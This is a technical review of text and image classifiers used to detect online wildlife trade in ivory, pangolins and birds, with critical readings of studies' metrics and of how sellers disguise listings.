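A word-count classifier learns from labelled listings how strongly each word points towards or away from the target. In *logistic regression*, a common version, every word has a weight. The software adds the weights of the words in a listing to a starting value, giving a total *s*, and converts the total into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s). With invented weights, the two listings come out like this:

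| | Weight | Figure | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| ivory | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| carved | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| antique | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| crack | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| figure | +2.0 | +2.0 | – |
| oak | −1.5 | – | −1.5 |
| mirror | −2.0 | – | −2.0 |
| finish | −1.5 | – | −1.5 |
| **Total** | | **2.0** | **−5.0** |
| **Probability of ivory** | | **88%** | **0.7%** |

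The word "finish" now lowers a listing's score without ruling the listing out. An ivory figure with a smooth finish would still get a total score of at least 0.5, which is a probability of at least 62%. But the method ignores word order, so "carved figure, ivory not bone" and "carved figure, bone not ivory" always get the same score.

Stringham, Moncayo and colleagues (2021) tested three text classifiers on advertisements from an Australian site where people sell pet birds, in *Text classification to streamline online wildlife trade analyses*. They labelled 16,509 advertisements, which took about 103 hours. About 58% offered the kinds of birds they wanted to study. The classifiers had to identify the rest so the researchers could remove them.

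| Kind of advertisement | Share of the total | F1 score | Labels needed for 99% of that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poultry, waterfowl and pigeons | 21.9% | above 0.95 | about 4,800 |
| "Junk" such as cages and food | 15.0% | slightly lower | about 9,300 |
| Requests to buy a bird | 4.8% | above 0.77 (best two classifiers) | about 6,300 |

Requests were the hardest to sort because they use much the same words as offers. More labels wouldn't have helped much, because the score had already levelled off. Junk listings needed the most labels, perhaps because people describe cages, toys and food in so many different words.

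None of this tested for illegal trade, and a collection in which more than half the listings are relevant is much easier to sort than most. But the method does save researchers time on one familiar site, and it costs almost nothing to run.

### Sorting without labels

Xu and colleagues had no labelled examples, so they used a *topic model*, which groups texts by words that tend to occur together. Over two weeks in summer 2019, they collected 138,357 tweets about ivory and pangolins. The model sorted the ivory tweets into 25 topics, and the researchers picked two whose typical words suggested selling. They read all 1,704 tweets in those topics and found 43 that promoted ivory.

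They also filtered the ivory tweets for six words, including "antique", "carved" and "price". This gave them 3,289 tweets to read, of which 46 promoted ivory. That is one for every 72 tweets read, compared with one for every 40 using the topic model. Combining the two lists and removing duplicates left 53 tweets from 38 users.

Since nobody read the other ivory tweets, 53 is a minimum. The two methods found 36 of the same tweets (43 + 46 − 53), and this overlap gives a rough idea of how many they missed. If the methods had worked independently, the estimated total would be 43 × 46 / 36, or about 55. But both favoured tweets that were openly about selling, so they probably missed the same ones, and the true total could be much higher.

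The figure and the mirror would probably land in the same topic, since both are carved antiques for sale. A topic model can reduce the number of listings to check, but a person still has to tell ivory from paint. The model also can't find sales that aren't in the data. Xu and colleagues read all 4,773 pangolin tweets and found no sales, but they had searched only on Twitter and in English, so this is weak evidence about the pangolin trade elsewhere.

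Later work uses topic models to support other methods. Learn to Sample uses one to form its clusters, and an LLM then does the labelling that Xu's team did by hand.

### Language models trained on labelled posts

BERT, which Google released in 2018, was an early language model that represents each word according to the words around it. It can treat "ivory" differently in "ivory finish" and "ivory figure", and it can distinguish "bone not ivory" from "ivory not bone". Researchers *fine-tune* it by continuing its training on labelled examples of their own task.

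Mou and colleagues built a dataset for this without depending on a keyword search. They started with nine of the ivory tweets that Xu's team had found and collected posts from the users behind them, from those users' followers and the accounts they followed, and from accounts one step further out. This produced more than ten million posts. A model ranked the posts by how closely they resembled ivory sales, and two people labelled about the top 2,500. The team then retrained the model on the new labels and used it to rank the posts again. After several rounds, they had 255 sale posts and 8,421 *hard negatives*, which are posts that the model ranked highly but that weren't sales.

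In *WildLLM*, Antala, Mou and Lee (2026) tested newer models on the same posts. They fine-tuned two small LLMs, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, after adding 179 sale posts written by other LLMs to the training data. Both studies tested on ten ordinary posts for every sale post, but they split the data differently.

| Method | Mou and colleagues: precision / recall | Antala and colleagues: precision / recall |
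|---|---|---|
| Contains "ivory" | 46% / 100% | 43% / 92% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 72% / 94% | 75% / 72% |
| RoBERTa (a later version of BERT), fine-tuned | 81% / 84% | 72% / 62% |
| Llama 3.1, instructions only | – | 69% / 69% |
| Llama 3.1, instructions and examples | – | 72% / 68% |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | – | 93% / 82% |
| Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned | – | 90% / 83% |

The 2026 test contains only 26 sale posts, so the apparently clear lead of fine-tuned LLMs is uncertain. In one run, the fine-tuned Llama found 20 of the 26, with one false positive among 255 ordinary posts. That result is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 58% to 89%. BERT's recall differs by 22 percentage points between the two studies, twice the gap between BERT and the fine-tuned Llama in the newer study. The drop in false positives, from about six with BERT to fewer than two on average, is somewhat more convincing.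 The artificial posts helped Llama find only about one more of the 26 sale posts.

Antala and colleagues' data also raises doubts. Mou and colleagues kept each seller's posts together so that a model couldn't score well just by recognising a seller from its training, but Antala and colleagues don't mention doing this. They also describe a post about an ivory chess set as non-commercial, although it announces a "new arrival" and invites direct messages. With so few sale posts, one or two wrong labels would noticeably change the scores.

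Both studies define the target as trade in wildlife products, legal or illegal. Some of the posts that count as correct answers advertise mammoth ivory, which CITES doesn't cover.

### Giving an LLM written instructions

An LLM can also sort listings without further training, using instructions such as "Flag the listing if any part of the object is made of ivory. Ivory as a colour does not count." A capable model should then flag the figure and pass over the mirror. If the target changes to include hippopotamus teeth, someone can add a sentence to the instructions instead of labelling thousands of listings again. But the model relies on what the seller wrote, so it may miss the figure if the seller calls it bone.

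Llama 3.1 did worse with instructions than BERT did with training, as the table shows, but it is a small model from 2024. Barbosa and colleagues compared a similar model with the much larger GPT-4 and with their own small classifiers, which had trained on GPT-4's labels. They tested on about 500 expert-labelled listings for each target. These are the F1 scores:

| Target | Llama 3, instructions only | GPT-4, instructions only | Small trained classifier |
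|---|---|---|---|
| Any animal product | 0.556 | 0.827 | 0.816 |
| Leather from listed animals | 0.781 | 0.850 | 0.855 |
| Shark, ray and chimaera products | 0.659 | 0.946 | 0.873 |

The group's claim that its small classifiers outperform LLMs holds for Llama but not for GPT-4, which practically tied with them on two targets and clearly beat them on sharks. The model's instructions for sharks excluded fossils and gave examples, which addresses one of the most common mistakes in that search. Toys and stamps with sharks on them are also easy to exclude with written instructions. Leather is harder to handle this way because titles such as "python bag" are ambiguous.

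The classifiers' scores depended heavily on which LLM labeled the training data. When the group used GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, the classifiers scored only 0.59 to 0.69. Today's cheap models may do much better, but none of these wildlife tests included a model released in 2026.

The same is true of a broader test. In *Detection of Illicit Content on Online Marketplaces using Large Language Models*, Tran, Nguyen and Wilson (2026) fine-tuned small versions of Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3 on 4,178 pages from the dark web, which requires special software to access. They measured *macro F1*, which averages the F1 scores of all categories and counts rare ones as much as common ones.

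| Model | Illicit or not | 40 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier (a support vector machine) | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

On the simple question, counting words worked as well as the best LLM. The LLMs did better when they had to tell categories apart, such as counterfeit credit cards and illegal drugs. The scores for 40 categories are rough, since the test had only 418 pages, about ten per category. The pages covered more than 20 languages, but Tran and colleagues don't report separate scores for languages or for wildlife. Dark-web pages also differ from listings on eBay or Facebook.

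LLMs can do more than answer yes or no. *Descriptive Analysis of Online Wildlife Products Using Vision Language Models* proposes having models describe each listing, including the product type, the species and its CITES status. Because the CITES lists change, it would be safer to have the model name the species and then look up its current status.

Platforms are adopting language models too. According to the Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online's *How AI is helping keep endangered species offline and in the wild* (2025), AI that analyses language is helping member companies identify prohibited listings quickly. In it, Grange names Alibaba and Meta among the companies with new AI detection. Outsiders can't easily check how well these systems work, because blocked listings never appear.

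### Many names, other species, other languages

GI-TOC advises recording each species under one preferred name but searching for all its names, including old scientific names and spelling variants. A puma, for example, is also called a cougar or a mountain lion, and its scientific name, *Puma concolor*, used to be *Felis concolor*. A search for sharks should include "dogfish".

Rare species usually have too few listings to train a classifier, so Stringham and colleagues suggest searching for approximate matches to their names. One measure of similarity, the Levenshtein distance, is the number of letters someone must add, remove or replace to turn one word into another. "Cockateil" is two replacements away from "cockatiel", so a search that allows two errors will find it. Short names are more likely to produce false matches. "Lory", a kind of parrot, is one letter away from "lorry", so the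 same search will also return listings for toy trucks.

Trained classifiers work poorly on kinds of listings they weren't trained on. Stringham and colleagues expect theirs to be less useful for birds in other countries and "almost entirely useless" for other groups of animals or in another language. Their classifier treats the word "cage" as a sign of a junk listing, but an advertisement for aquarium fish is more likely to mention a tank. Barbosa and colleagues likewise had to train separate classifiers for leather and sharks. An LLM with written instructions avoids much of this problem because its training data already included some information about things like fish tanks and shark fossils.

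Language is probably the largest gap in the evidence. The ivory, pangolin and pet-bird studies all used English text. The broadest of Barbosa's three datasets included some sites in other languages, but it has only one overall score, not separate scores by language. Gray and Haysom's two-year count covers advertisements in several languages, from monitors on four continents. Current LLMs can process many languages, but a model that can read standard Indonesian may not recognize the name bird dealers in Java use for a particular songbird. GI-TOC recommends that native speakers choose the search terms and that investigators use machine translation mainly to understand what they find. A seller in a Spanish-speaking country may be addressing Chinese-speaking buyers, in which case the search needs both languages.

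## Recognising animals and animal products in photographs

Image models can catch some of the listings that text classifiers miss. A seller can evade a text classifier by calling an ivory figure "bone", but buyers will usually still want to see the figure, and a photograph needs no translation. Recognising wildlife in photographs, however, involves three quite different tasks.

One use of image recognition is naming the species, which matters when the law treats similar animals differently. Wild Me's *The first AI-based mobile app for shark and ray fin identification* describes Fin Finder, which helps customs inspectors identify sharks and rays from photographs of their fins. Its first version covers 35 species, 14 of them on CITES Appendix II, and its developers used over 15,000 fin images.

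Animal products are hard to recognise because carving, drying or polishing removes most of the features that identify the animal. Even when a live animal's species is obvious, it may be unclear whether anyone is selling it. A tourist's photograph of a slow loris in a tree and a dealer's photograph of one in a cage show the same species, so a model has to judge from the setting.

### Adapting a network that already recognises objects

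Most of the models in this section are *convolutional neural networks*, which slide small filters over a picture. Filters in the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those responses to detect textures and shapes. The last layer turns the result into a score for each category.

Learning all these filters from nothing takes a huge number of pictures. Researchers usually start with a network that has already learned to sort ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs of animals and everyday objects. Reusing it for a new task is called *transfer learning*. With DenseNet121, a network that appears in three of the studies below, the cheapest version goes like this:

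1. Remove the last layer, which scores ImageNet's 1,000 categories.
2. Add a new last layer with two outputs, such as "captive" and "wild". It receives 1,024 numbers from the layer before, so it has 2 × 1,024 weights and two starting values, or 2,050 numbers to learn.
3. Freeze the other seven million or so numbers in the network and train only the new ones.

A few thousand photographs can be enough for that. Researchers can then unfreeze the other layers and let the whole network adjust slowly.

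Image-recognition models differ in how precisely they locate an item in a photograph. Given a picture of an ivory bangle on a tray of plastic ones, a *classification* model assigns one label to the whole picture, so it may miss the ivory among the plastic. *Object detection* draws a box around each bangle and labels it. *Semantic segmentation* labels every pixel as ivory, not ivory or background, which traces the bangle's outline but would merge two ivory bangles if they touched. More detailed output takes more work from the people who label the training pictures. They choose a category for classification, draw boxes for detection and trace outlines for segmentation.

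### Judging whether an animal is for sale

In *Towards automatic detection of wildlife trade using machine vision models*, Kulkarni and Di Minin (2022) trained 24 models to tell captive mammals from wild ones. Over four months, they downloaded 3,051 pictures from a website where people sell exotic mammals to each other. They collected another 2,505 pictures of the same species in the wild from iNaturalist, where people post wildlife sightings. Because the species matched, a model couldn't succeed just by learning which species people sell.

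Watermarks in particular places on some pictures were another possible shortcut, so the researchers processed the two groups slightly differently to remove them. A model might also treat any carpet or cage as a sign of a sale, so they made a second training set with 705 extra pictures of things like empty cages, tables and human hands, all labelled as not for sale.

The researchers tested the models on pictures from the same sources as the training data and on two outside sets of about 1,250 pictures. Each outside set had 250 newer pictures from the sales site and about 1,000 general photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. These are averages for eight networks with only the last layer retrained:

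| Test pictures | F-score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 0.94 | 94% |
| Outside set without pets | 0.72 | 77% |
| Outside set with some cats and dogs | 0.69 | 73% |

Only a fifth of the outside pictures showed animals for sale, so a program that always output "no" would have been right 80% of the time. The average network did worse, but the four best architectures averaged 84%. Adding pictures of cages and furniture greatly improved average accuracy on the outside sets, which was only 48% without them.

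The best of the 24 models had F-scores of 0.75 to 0.87 on the outside test sets. These scores seem to average the two classes, which makes them higher than the score for detecting sales alone. For example, the four best architectures had an average F-score of 0.76 at 84% accuracy, or about 197 mistakes per test. Even if they had found all 250 animals for sale, their F1 score for that class would be at most 500 / (500 + 197), or 0.72.

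University of Helsinki's *New AI methods to tackle the illegal wildlife trade on the Internet* says the models performed well on data from a source unrelated to the training data, but this is true only of the Flickr pictures. All the pictures of animals for sale came from the same website as those used in training, so the test couldn't show whether the models would recognise another site's sales photographs. Kulkarni and Di Minin compared the site's pictures with some from Twitter, Facebook Marketplace and Google and couldn't tell them apart by eye, which is reassuring but doesn't test the models.

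For *Detecting wildlife trafficking in images from online platforms*, Cardoso, Bryukhova and colleagues (2023) collected 2,131 usable images, about half showing pangolins or their parts and half showing markets without any. One set of classifiers separated these two groups, and another separated whole pangolins from parts such as scales. The team also trained three object detectors to locate pangolins in the images.

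Cardoso and colleagues report that their models found over 90% of potential instances of pangolin trade, missing some in dark or shaded pictures. "Potential" is important here. The pangolin pictures included live animals in their natural habitat, and neither set of classifiers had to separate those from animals for sale. The result shows that a network can learn to recognise a pangolin from a modest number of pictures, but it says less about recognising a sale. (Even a correct "captive" label wouldn't prove that a sale was illegal.)

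### Ivory, scales and fangs

*Detection of trade in products derived from threatened species using machine learning* (Kulkarni, Wu and Di Minin, 2025) is the largest of these studies on products. IFAW staff compiled its 39,941 images, which include look-alikes made of materials such as wood, marble and plastic.

| | Wildlife products | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Elephant** | 6,893 ivory; 5,409 "ambiguous mammoth"; 414 antique ivory; 22 skin | 12,890 |
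| **Pangolin** | 427 raw scales; 283 crafted scales; 226 claws; 65 "parched" scales | 1,661 |
| **Tiger** | 1,993 "ambiguous" fangs; 538 claws; 399 "ambiguous" bone; 72 other | 8,649 |

About 80% of the tiger products are labelled "ambiguous", presumably because the labellers couldn't be sure from a picture. A model that labels an ambiguous fang "tiger" is marked correct for matching a doubtful label. Its score therefore can't be used to judge how well it tells tiger fangs from good fakes.

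The model was a Faster R-CNN, which detects objects in two stages. A DenseNet121 network first converts the picture into a grid of features, which a small network uses to propose boxes that might contain an object. The second stage gives each box a category or rejects it as background, and adjusts the box's edges. A commercial annotation company drew the training boxes. Where pangolin scales lay in a pile, its staff could draw one box around the whole pile.

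This makes the usual measure of box quality hard to interpret. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the annotator's box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Suppose ten equal scales fill an annotator's box, and the model boxes each scale separately. Each small box covers a tenth of the large one, so all ten count as wrong. The model's mean average precision of 0.60 (1 would be perfect) probably understates how useful it is, so Kulkarni and colleagues also measured how often it chose the right category.

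They also tried a different *loss function*, the formula that measures how wrong each prediction is and whose value training tries to reduce. The standard formula, cross-entropy, is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. Almost all proposed boxes contain only background, so the small losses from thousands of these easy cases can add up to more than the loss from one difficult pangolin scale.

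*Focal loss* reduces the influence of easy cases by multiplying cross-entropy by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If γ is 2, the loss for an easy background box with *p* = 0.9 falls from 0.105 to 0.001, while the loss for a difficult scale with *p* = 0.3 falls only from 1.20 to 0.59. The scale then counts about 560 times as much as the background box, up from 11 times. Kulkarni and colleagues used an asymmetric version, which can apply a different γ when an object is absent. It failed badly, although in theory it suits this kind of imbalance.

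| Share of images in the right category | One model, cross-entropy | Separate models, cross-entropy | One model, asymmetric focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 71.1% | 65.0% | 30.7% |
| Pangolin | 93.6% | 70.6% | 3.3% |
| Tiger | 90.3% | 82.7% | 9.2% |
| Look-alikes | 82.1% | – | 51.7% |

Recall for boxes barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.59. That measure allows up to 100 boxes per picture and doesn't penalise wrong ones, so the model was probably still finding the objects but mislabelling them or adding many false boxes.

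In Kulkarni and colleagues' tests, the combined model did better than separate models for elephants, tigers and pangolins. The improvement was largest for pangolins, which had the fewest pictures. These results contradict their suggestion that separate models may be more accurate for elephants and tigers.

The pangolin and tiger figures in the table, both above 90%, may be the wrong way round. They come from the preprint's results section, but its abstract gives 90.2% for pangolins and 93.5% for tigers. Kulkarni's slides, *End-to-End Pipeline for an App-Based Machine Learning Tool* (2024), give the same figures as the abstract. So does *KI-App erkennt illegale Wildtierprodukte im Netz* (2026), an article in the Swiss magazine Tierwelt about the version published in *Conservation Biology*. But the article lists the preprint among its sources, so it doesn't settle the question.

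The published overall accuracy of 84.2% matches the plain average of the accuracies for the four categories, which gives 1,001 pangolin pictures as much weight as 23,200 look-alikes. In a collection with the same mix as the full dataset, the model would get about 80% of pictures right.

Kulkarni and colleagues also put the model into a phone app that lets users photograph an object and get an answer from a server. They tested it on 138 new images, too few to measure its performance precisely.

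| | Correct | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 38 | 39 | 97.4% |
| Pangolin | 38 | 39 | 97.4% |
| Tiger | 35 | 39 | 89.7% |
| Non-wildlife | 15 | 21 | 71.4% |
| **Overall** | **126** | **138** | **91.3%** |

Half of the 12 mistakes were on non-wildlife objects, although these made up only 15% of the test. If these objects had been as common as in the full dataset (58%), the same error rates would give an overall accuracy of about 81%. An inspector at a market or an airport would also see far more ordinary objects than this test included. The score for elephant products was much higher than in the main test (71.1%), so the new pictures were probably easier.

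### Why ivory is so hard

Elephant products scored lowest in the main test despite having nearly 13 times as many pictures as pangolin products, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the main problem. Pangolin scales have a distinctive shape, but a carver can make the same figure from ivory, bone, horn or plastic.

Heatmaps showing which parts of a picture most influenced the model support the same conclusion. In the ivory example, the model responded strongly to the carved details and somewhat to the hand holding the object, although carving is a poor guide to the material and the hand is irrelevant to it. In some other pictures that the model identified correctly, the heatmap highlighted the background instead of the object. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that such maps are hard to interpret for this kind of model, but think it may sometimes rely on the background to identify ivory.

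To tell elephant or mammoth ivory from bone, experts look for *Schreger lines*, a cross-hatched pattern that bone lacks. The lines cross at wider angles in elephant ivory than in mammoth ivory, so experts can sometimes tell these apart too. The Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online reports that AI models now search for Schreger lines to identify elephant ivory.

A photograph often can't show the crossing lines in ivory. They appear where the carver has cut across the tusk, which may be only on the base of a figure or the edge of a bangle, and a seller can leave that side out of the pictures. The lines are also fine, so compression, blur or a reflection can hide them. Even when they are visible, the camera's position can change the angle at which they appear to cross. Lines that cross at 120° can appear to cross at 82° if the camera is 60° from a head-on view of the surface.

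Mammoth ivory is a particular problem because it has the lines but CITES doesn't cover it. The IFAW images labelled "ambiguous mammoth" make up 42% of the elephant products in Kulkarni and colleagues' dataset. Kulkarni and colleagues count these images as elephant when they report accuracy, so their results don't show whether the model can tell a legal mammoth carving from an illegal elephant one.

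### An attempt to tell ivory from bone

Tamosiunas and colleagues trained a segmentation model on this narrower problem in October 2026. They used 410 images for training and validation and 131 for testing. The test set had 73 pictures of carved ivory and 58 of bone objects, and an ivory expert checked the labels.

The model is a *U-Net*. Its first half shrinks the picture in steps to identify what it contains, and its second half expands the result back to full size to locate each thing. Direct links between the halves preserve detail that the shrinking would otherwise lose. The first half is a ResNet34 network already trained on ImageNet.

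For every pixel, the model estimates the probability of ivory, bone and background. The software ignores the background pixels and averages the rest into one score for the object:

score = average of (p_ivory − p_bone) / (p_ivory + p_bone)

The paper prints this as a sum, but the score is supposed to stay between −1 and +1, and only an average would do that. A score above 0.3 means ivory, a score below −0.3 means bone, and anything in between is "uncertain".

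Here is an example with invented numbers for the carved fisherman from the eBay listing. Suppose 60% of the figure's pixels have an ivory probability of 0.8 and a bone probability of 0.1. Each contributes 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.78. A lamp reflects off the other 40%, and the model gives those pixels 0.2 for ivory and 0.6 for bone, so each contributes −0.4 / 0.8, or −0.50. The score is 0.6 × 0.78 − 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.27, so the answer is "uncertain". Without the reflection, the score would be 0.78, which is clearly ivory.

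Tamosiunas and colleagues found that bright spots could mislead the model even when Schreger lines were visible. The model also tended to label dark objects as ivory and well-lit ones as bone.

The best version classified 59% of the test pictures correctly and 14% incorrectly, and was uncertain about the other 27%. When it did give an answer, it was therefore right about 81% of the time, though the paper also gives this figure as 83%. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.81, meaning it would score a random ivory picture higher than a random bone picture 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

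The model's F1 score was 0.72 with the uncertain pictures included, but a program that labelled every picture ivory would also score 0.72, because ivory made up 56% of the 131 test pictures. The mix behind the published score may be slightly different, since the team expanded the test set to about 800 pictures by adding altered copies. The AUC is better evidence that the model had learned something about ivory.

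Tamosiunas and colleagues call 81% strong compared with how well an ivory expert would do with only limited-resolution photographs. They may be right, but they didn't test any experts and suggest doing so in future work. For now, the model could help decide which listings an expert should look at first, but it isn't accurate enough to identify the material on its own.

### Training photographs and sellers' photographs

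All 131 test pictures came from Wikimedia Commons, a library of freely usable images. The training set combined pictures from the same library with high-resolution photographs from the University of Portsmouth and the team's own camera. Most of the pictures show professionally photographed specimens, including museum exhibits. Sellers' pictures are more likely to be dark, badly framed or partly blocked, and some sellers hide identifying features on purpose.

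Because lighting affects this model so much, it may not score as well on photographs from eBay. It could easily misclassify a dim phone picture of a bone carving as ivory. Tamosiunas and colleagues hoped that labelling individual pixels would make the model less sensitive to picture quality, but their findings about light suggest that this sensitivity remains a serious problem. They estimate that a working system would need more than 10,000 images from marketplaces, including badly lit and deliberately misleading ones.

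Resolution matters too. The team's camera took pictures of 5,184 × 3,456 pixels, but the software reduced every picture to 400 × 400, less than a hundredth as many pixels. At that size, each pixel covers a quarter of a millimetre of a 10 cm carving that fills the picture's width. If the carving takes up only a quarter of the width, each pixel covers a full millimetre, and fine lines may disappear before the model processes the picture.

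The best of the model's four versions was trained on randomly chosen parts of each picture, enlarged to fill the frame, which may have helped by preserving some of the detail. Randomly changing the colours as well made the results worse, and the model then classified most things as ivory.

Photographs can be better when the person inspecting the product takes them. A customs inspector using Fin Finder can lay a fin flat and retake a poor picture, whereas someone checking a listing has only the pictures the seller chose.

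### Similar species and young animals

Some animals are hard to tell apart even in good photographs. Kulkarni and Di Minin point out that many wild cats resemble domestic cats, especially as kittens, and that some dogs look like wolves. Their models did slightly worse on the test set that included pets, though the models only had to judge the setting. These similarities matter more when a model has to name the species, because young animals can lack the markings or proportions that identify adults. Its training pictures need to include young animals, since dealers often sell them.

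Confusing two species matters more under some trade rules than others. CITES bans commercial trade in all eight pangolin species, so a model that recognises a pangolin scale doesn't need to identify the species. Confusing two sharks can matter a great deal if only one is listed in a CITES appendix. Fin Finder's first version had many such possible pairs, because 14 of its 35 species were listed. For these pairs, naming both candidates would be more useful than naming one without showing the uncertainty.

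### Newer models and platforms' own tools

The networks in these studies are old designs. Faster R-CNN and U-Net date from 2015 and DenseNet from around 2017, yet Tamosiunas and colleagues were still using a U-Net in October 2026. Such networks need little computing power to run and can learn from small datasets, but their scores are weak evidence of what current general models can do.

A general *multimodal* model, which takes both text and images, could compare the seller's description with the photographs, examine an enlarged part of a picture, or report that a photograph of a carving's base is needed. But no model can recover Schreger lines that aren't visible in the photograph.

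Testing a current model on the images released by Tamosiunas and colleagues could give misleading results, because Wikimedia Commons pictures are public and often have captions that name the material. A general model may have seen these pictures and captions in training. A fairer test would use new photographs from sellers, labelled by experts who had examined the objects themselves.

Platforms have more suitable pictures than anyone else. However, eBay's software scans listings for keywords such as "ivory" but can't identify ivory from the photographs, according to Tamosiunas and colleagues. In China, the AI Guardian from IFAW and the technology company Baidu covers 34 species with an average accuracy of 86%, according to IFAW's *Disrupting Wildlife Cybercrime* (2024).

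## Finding listings whose sellers hide what they sell

The seller of the ivory fisherman could avoid the word "ivory" by calling the figure bone, using a code word that collectors know, or posting photographs with no description. Each choice evades some detectors but not others, because the listing must still let buyers recognize what is for sale.

| What the seller does | What this defeats | What a detector can still use |
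|---|---|---|
| Uses a code word | Keyword rules, and classifiers that trained before the word came into use | Photograph, surrounding words, the seller's other listings |
| Names a false material | Keyword rules and most text classifiers | Photograph, name of the object, perhaps price and bids |
| Misspells the word | Exact keyword matching | Approximate matching |
| Puts the words in the picture | Anything that reads only the text fields | Software that reads text in images |
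| Writes nothing, or only "have a look" | All methods based on the seller's text | Photograph, seller's history, buyers' questions |
| Picks an unrelated category | Searches limited to one category | Text and photograph |
| Calls the sale an adoption | Models that look for signs of a sale | Species in the photograph, a "fee" |
| Borrows or generates a photograph | Image models | Text, seller's history, a search for earlier copies of the picture |

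Tamosiunas and colleagues name misspelling words, putting text in pictures and leaving text out as common ways sellers evade text filters. GI-TOC adds listing items in an unrelated category, and The Independent's *More than 1,600 live primates listed for sale online* (2026) describes sales presented as adoptions. None of these sources measures how often sellers use each method. The best figures are for listings that give a false material or use code words.

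Price is the least certain entry in the last column. The metadata classifier from 2015 used prices and bids with some success, but every listing in its data contained the word "ivory", so its performance on ivory sold under other names is unknown. Sellers can also hide the price. In its 2016 survey of Chinese websites, TRAFFIC found that many dealers wrote "price available upon request" or entered a figure such as 1 or 999999.

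### Ivory described as bone

In a 2020 study, Sofia Venturini and David Roberts of the University of Kent measured false descriptions without needing to know any code words, by searching for an object instead of a material. They chose netsuke, small Japanese carvings, many of which are elephant ivory. Collectors look for them by name, so even a seller who lies about the material can hardly leave out the word "netsuke". Miller summarises the study in *Elephant ivory continues to be disguised and sold on eBay*.

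In March 2018, the researchers collected 3,214 netsuke listings from eBay UK's Antiques category and compared the material each seller had stated with the photographs. They counted a carving as likely elephant ivory if they could clearly see Schreger lines, the cross-hatching described earlier, and as suspected if the lines were faint or the picture was too poor to show them. They found 72 likely and 72 suspected items, together 4.5% of the total. Only one seller had entered ivory in the material field, and had misspelled it.

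Sellers had described 512 of the carvings as some kind of bone or antler. The photographs suggested otherwise for many of them.

| What the photographs showed | Carvings sold as bone | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bone | 218 | 43% |
| Elephant ivory, likely | 42 | 8% |
| Elephant ivory, suspected | 30 | 6% |
| Other ivory, such as mammoth or walrus | 113 | 22% |
| Something else, or unclear | 109 | 21% |

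The word "bone" in a listing is therefore a clue that the carving may be elephant ivory. Elephant ivory made up 14% of the "bone" carvings but less than 3% of the others. A rule that flagged every "bone" netsuke would find half of the 144 elephant ivory items, but six out of seven alerts would be wrong. If moderators wanted to remove ivory of any kind, about 36% of the alerts would be right.

Some of these sellers may have been mistaken. Many also described resin copies as bone, which suggests that they either didn't know the material or wanted to make a cheap object sound better. The identifications are uncertain too. When two people independently checked a sample of 100 listings, they initially agreed on only 11 of the 17 that at least one of them thought were elephant ivory.

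A month later, 38 of the 72 likely items had sold, and one listing had been taken down. Eight other netsuke listings had disappeared before the researchers could examine their pictures. Miller reports that eBay removed between 1.3% and 6.9% of the elephant ivory. The upper figure could be too low. If all eight missing listings were likely elephant ivory, the removals would come to 9 out of 80, or 11%, though the researchers couldn't tell whether eBay or the seller had removed them.

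### Code words on four eBay sites

In *Code word usage in the online ivory trade*, Alfino and Roberts (2018) searched eBay for code words that sellers use to disguise ivory. They started with 30 words and phrases that IFAW had linked to ivory in 2014, and kept 19 after dropping those that were redundant, too generic or hard to translate. In January and February 2017, they searched for these terms, translated where necessary, in the Antiques sections of eBay's British, French, Italian and Spanish sites. They replaced each code word with a letter in the paper to avoid helping sellers.

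The researchers examined 15,152 listings and found 183 elephant ivory items from 113 sellers. Only about one listing in 83 was elephant ivory, so a site that blocked these words would remove dozens of other listings for each ivory one. The count is a minimum, because they accepted an item only if they could see Schreger lines and checked only the first 100 results when a search returned more than 5,000.

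Six of the 19 code words produced 276 finds, nearly 80% of the total. That implies about 350 finds in all, far more than the number of items. Some items appeared on more than one national site, which explains part of the difference. The rest must come from listings that matched more than one code word, with an average of about one and a half per listing. This overlap helps detection because a filter that misses one word may catch the same listing through another.

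The researchers then ranked the words in each country by how much ivory searches for each one found. The rankings were unexpectedly similar. The correlations, where 1 means an identical order, were between 0.80 and 0.88 among France, Italy and Spain, and between 0.60 and 0.70 for comparisons with the UK.

The four samples overlap, so some of the apparent similarity in vocabulary across the four languages may come from the same sellers appearing on several sites. The Spanish site showed 42 ivory items, although only 12 of the items in the whole study were physically in Spain. The search words also all came from one list, so the searches couldn't find a code word that only Italians use.

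According to the University of Kent's announcement, *DICE research uncovers illegal ivory dealers starting to use similar code words*, the ivory trade is standardising around set terms. The study covered three weeks, which is too short to show such a change.

Code words are common in some wildlife markets and rare in others. *What's in a name?* (D'Cruze, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes traders in India using them to evade the authorities. *The illegal wildlife digital market* (Xu, Cai and Mackey, 2020) examined Chinese-language posts on Facebook and found 639 that seemed to offer wildlife for sale. Sellers used a code word instead of the animal's name in 47% of these posts, and in 64% of those offering elephant products.

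Most sellers of pet reptiles in Britain name their animals plainly. Lynn and Roberts, in *Nomenclature in the online reptile trade*, found common English names in about three-quarters of the listings on four platforms and slang in only 2–3%. Much of that trade is legal, so these sellers have less reason to hide what they sell. A search for common names would still miss some important listings, because seven of the ten listings for Critically Endangered species used the scientific name.

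### Do sellers have to stay findable?

Alfino and Roberts suggest that a global market may push sellers towards the same conventions, which could make them easier to catch. This seems plausible because a code word is useless unless strangers understand it, and an investigator can learn any code word that a buyer in another country can.

When a site blocks a standard code word, sellers can agree on another. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) write in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* that this leaves moderators one step behind. How well blocking works depends a lot on how fast the words change.

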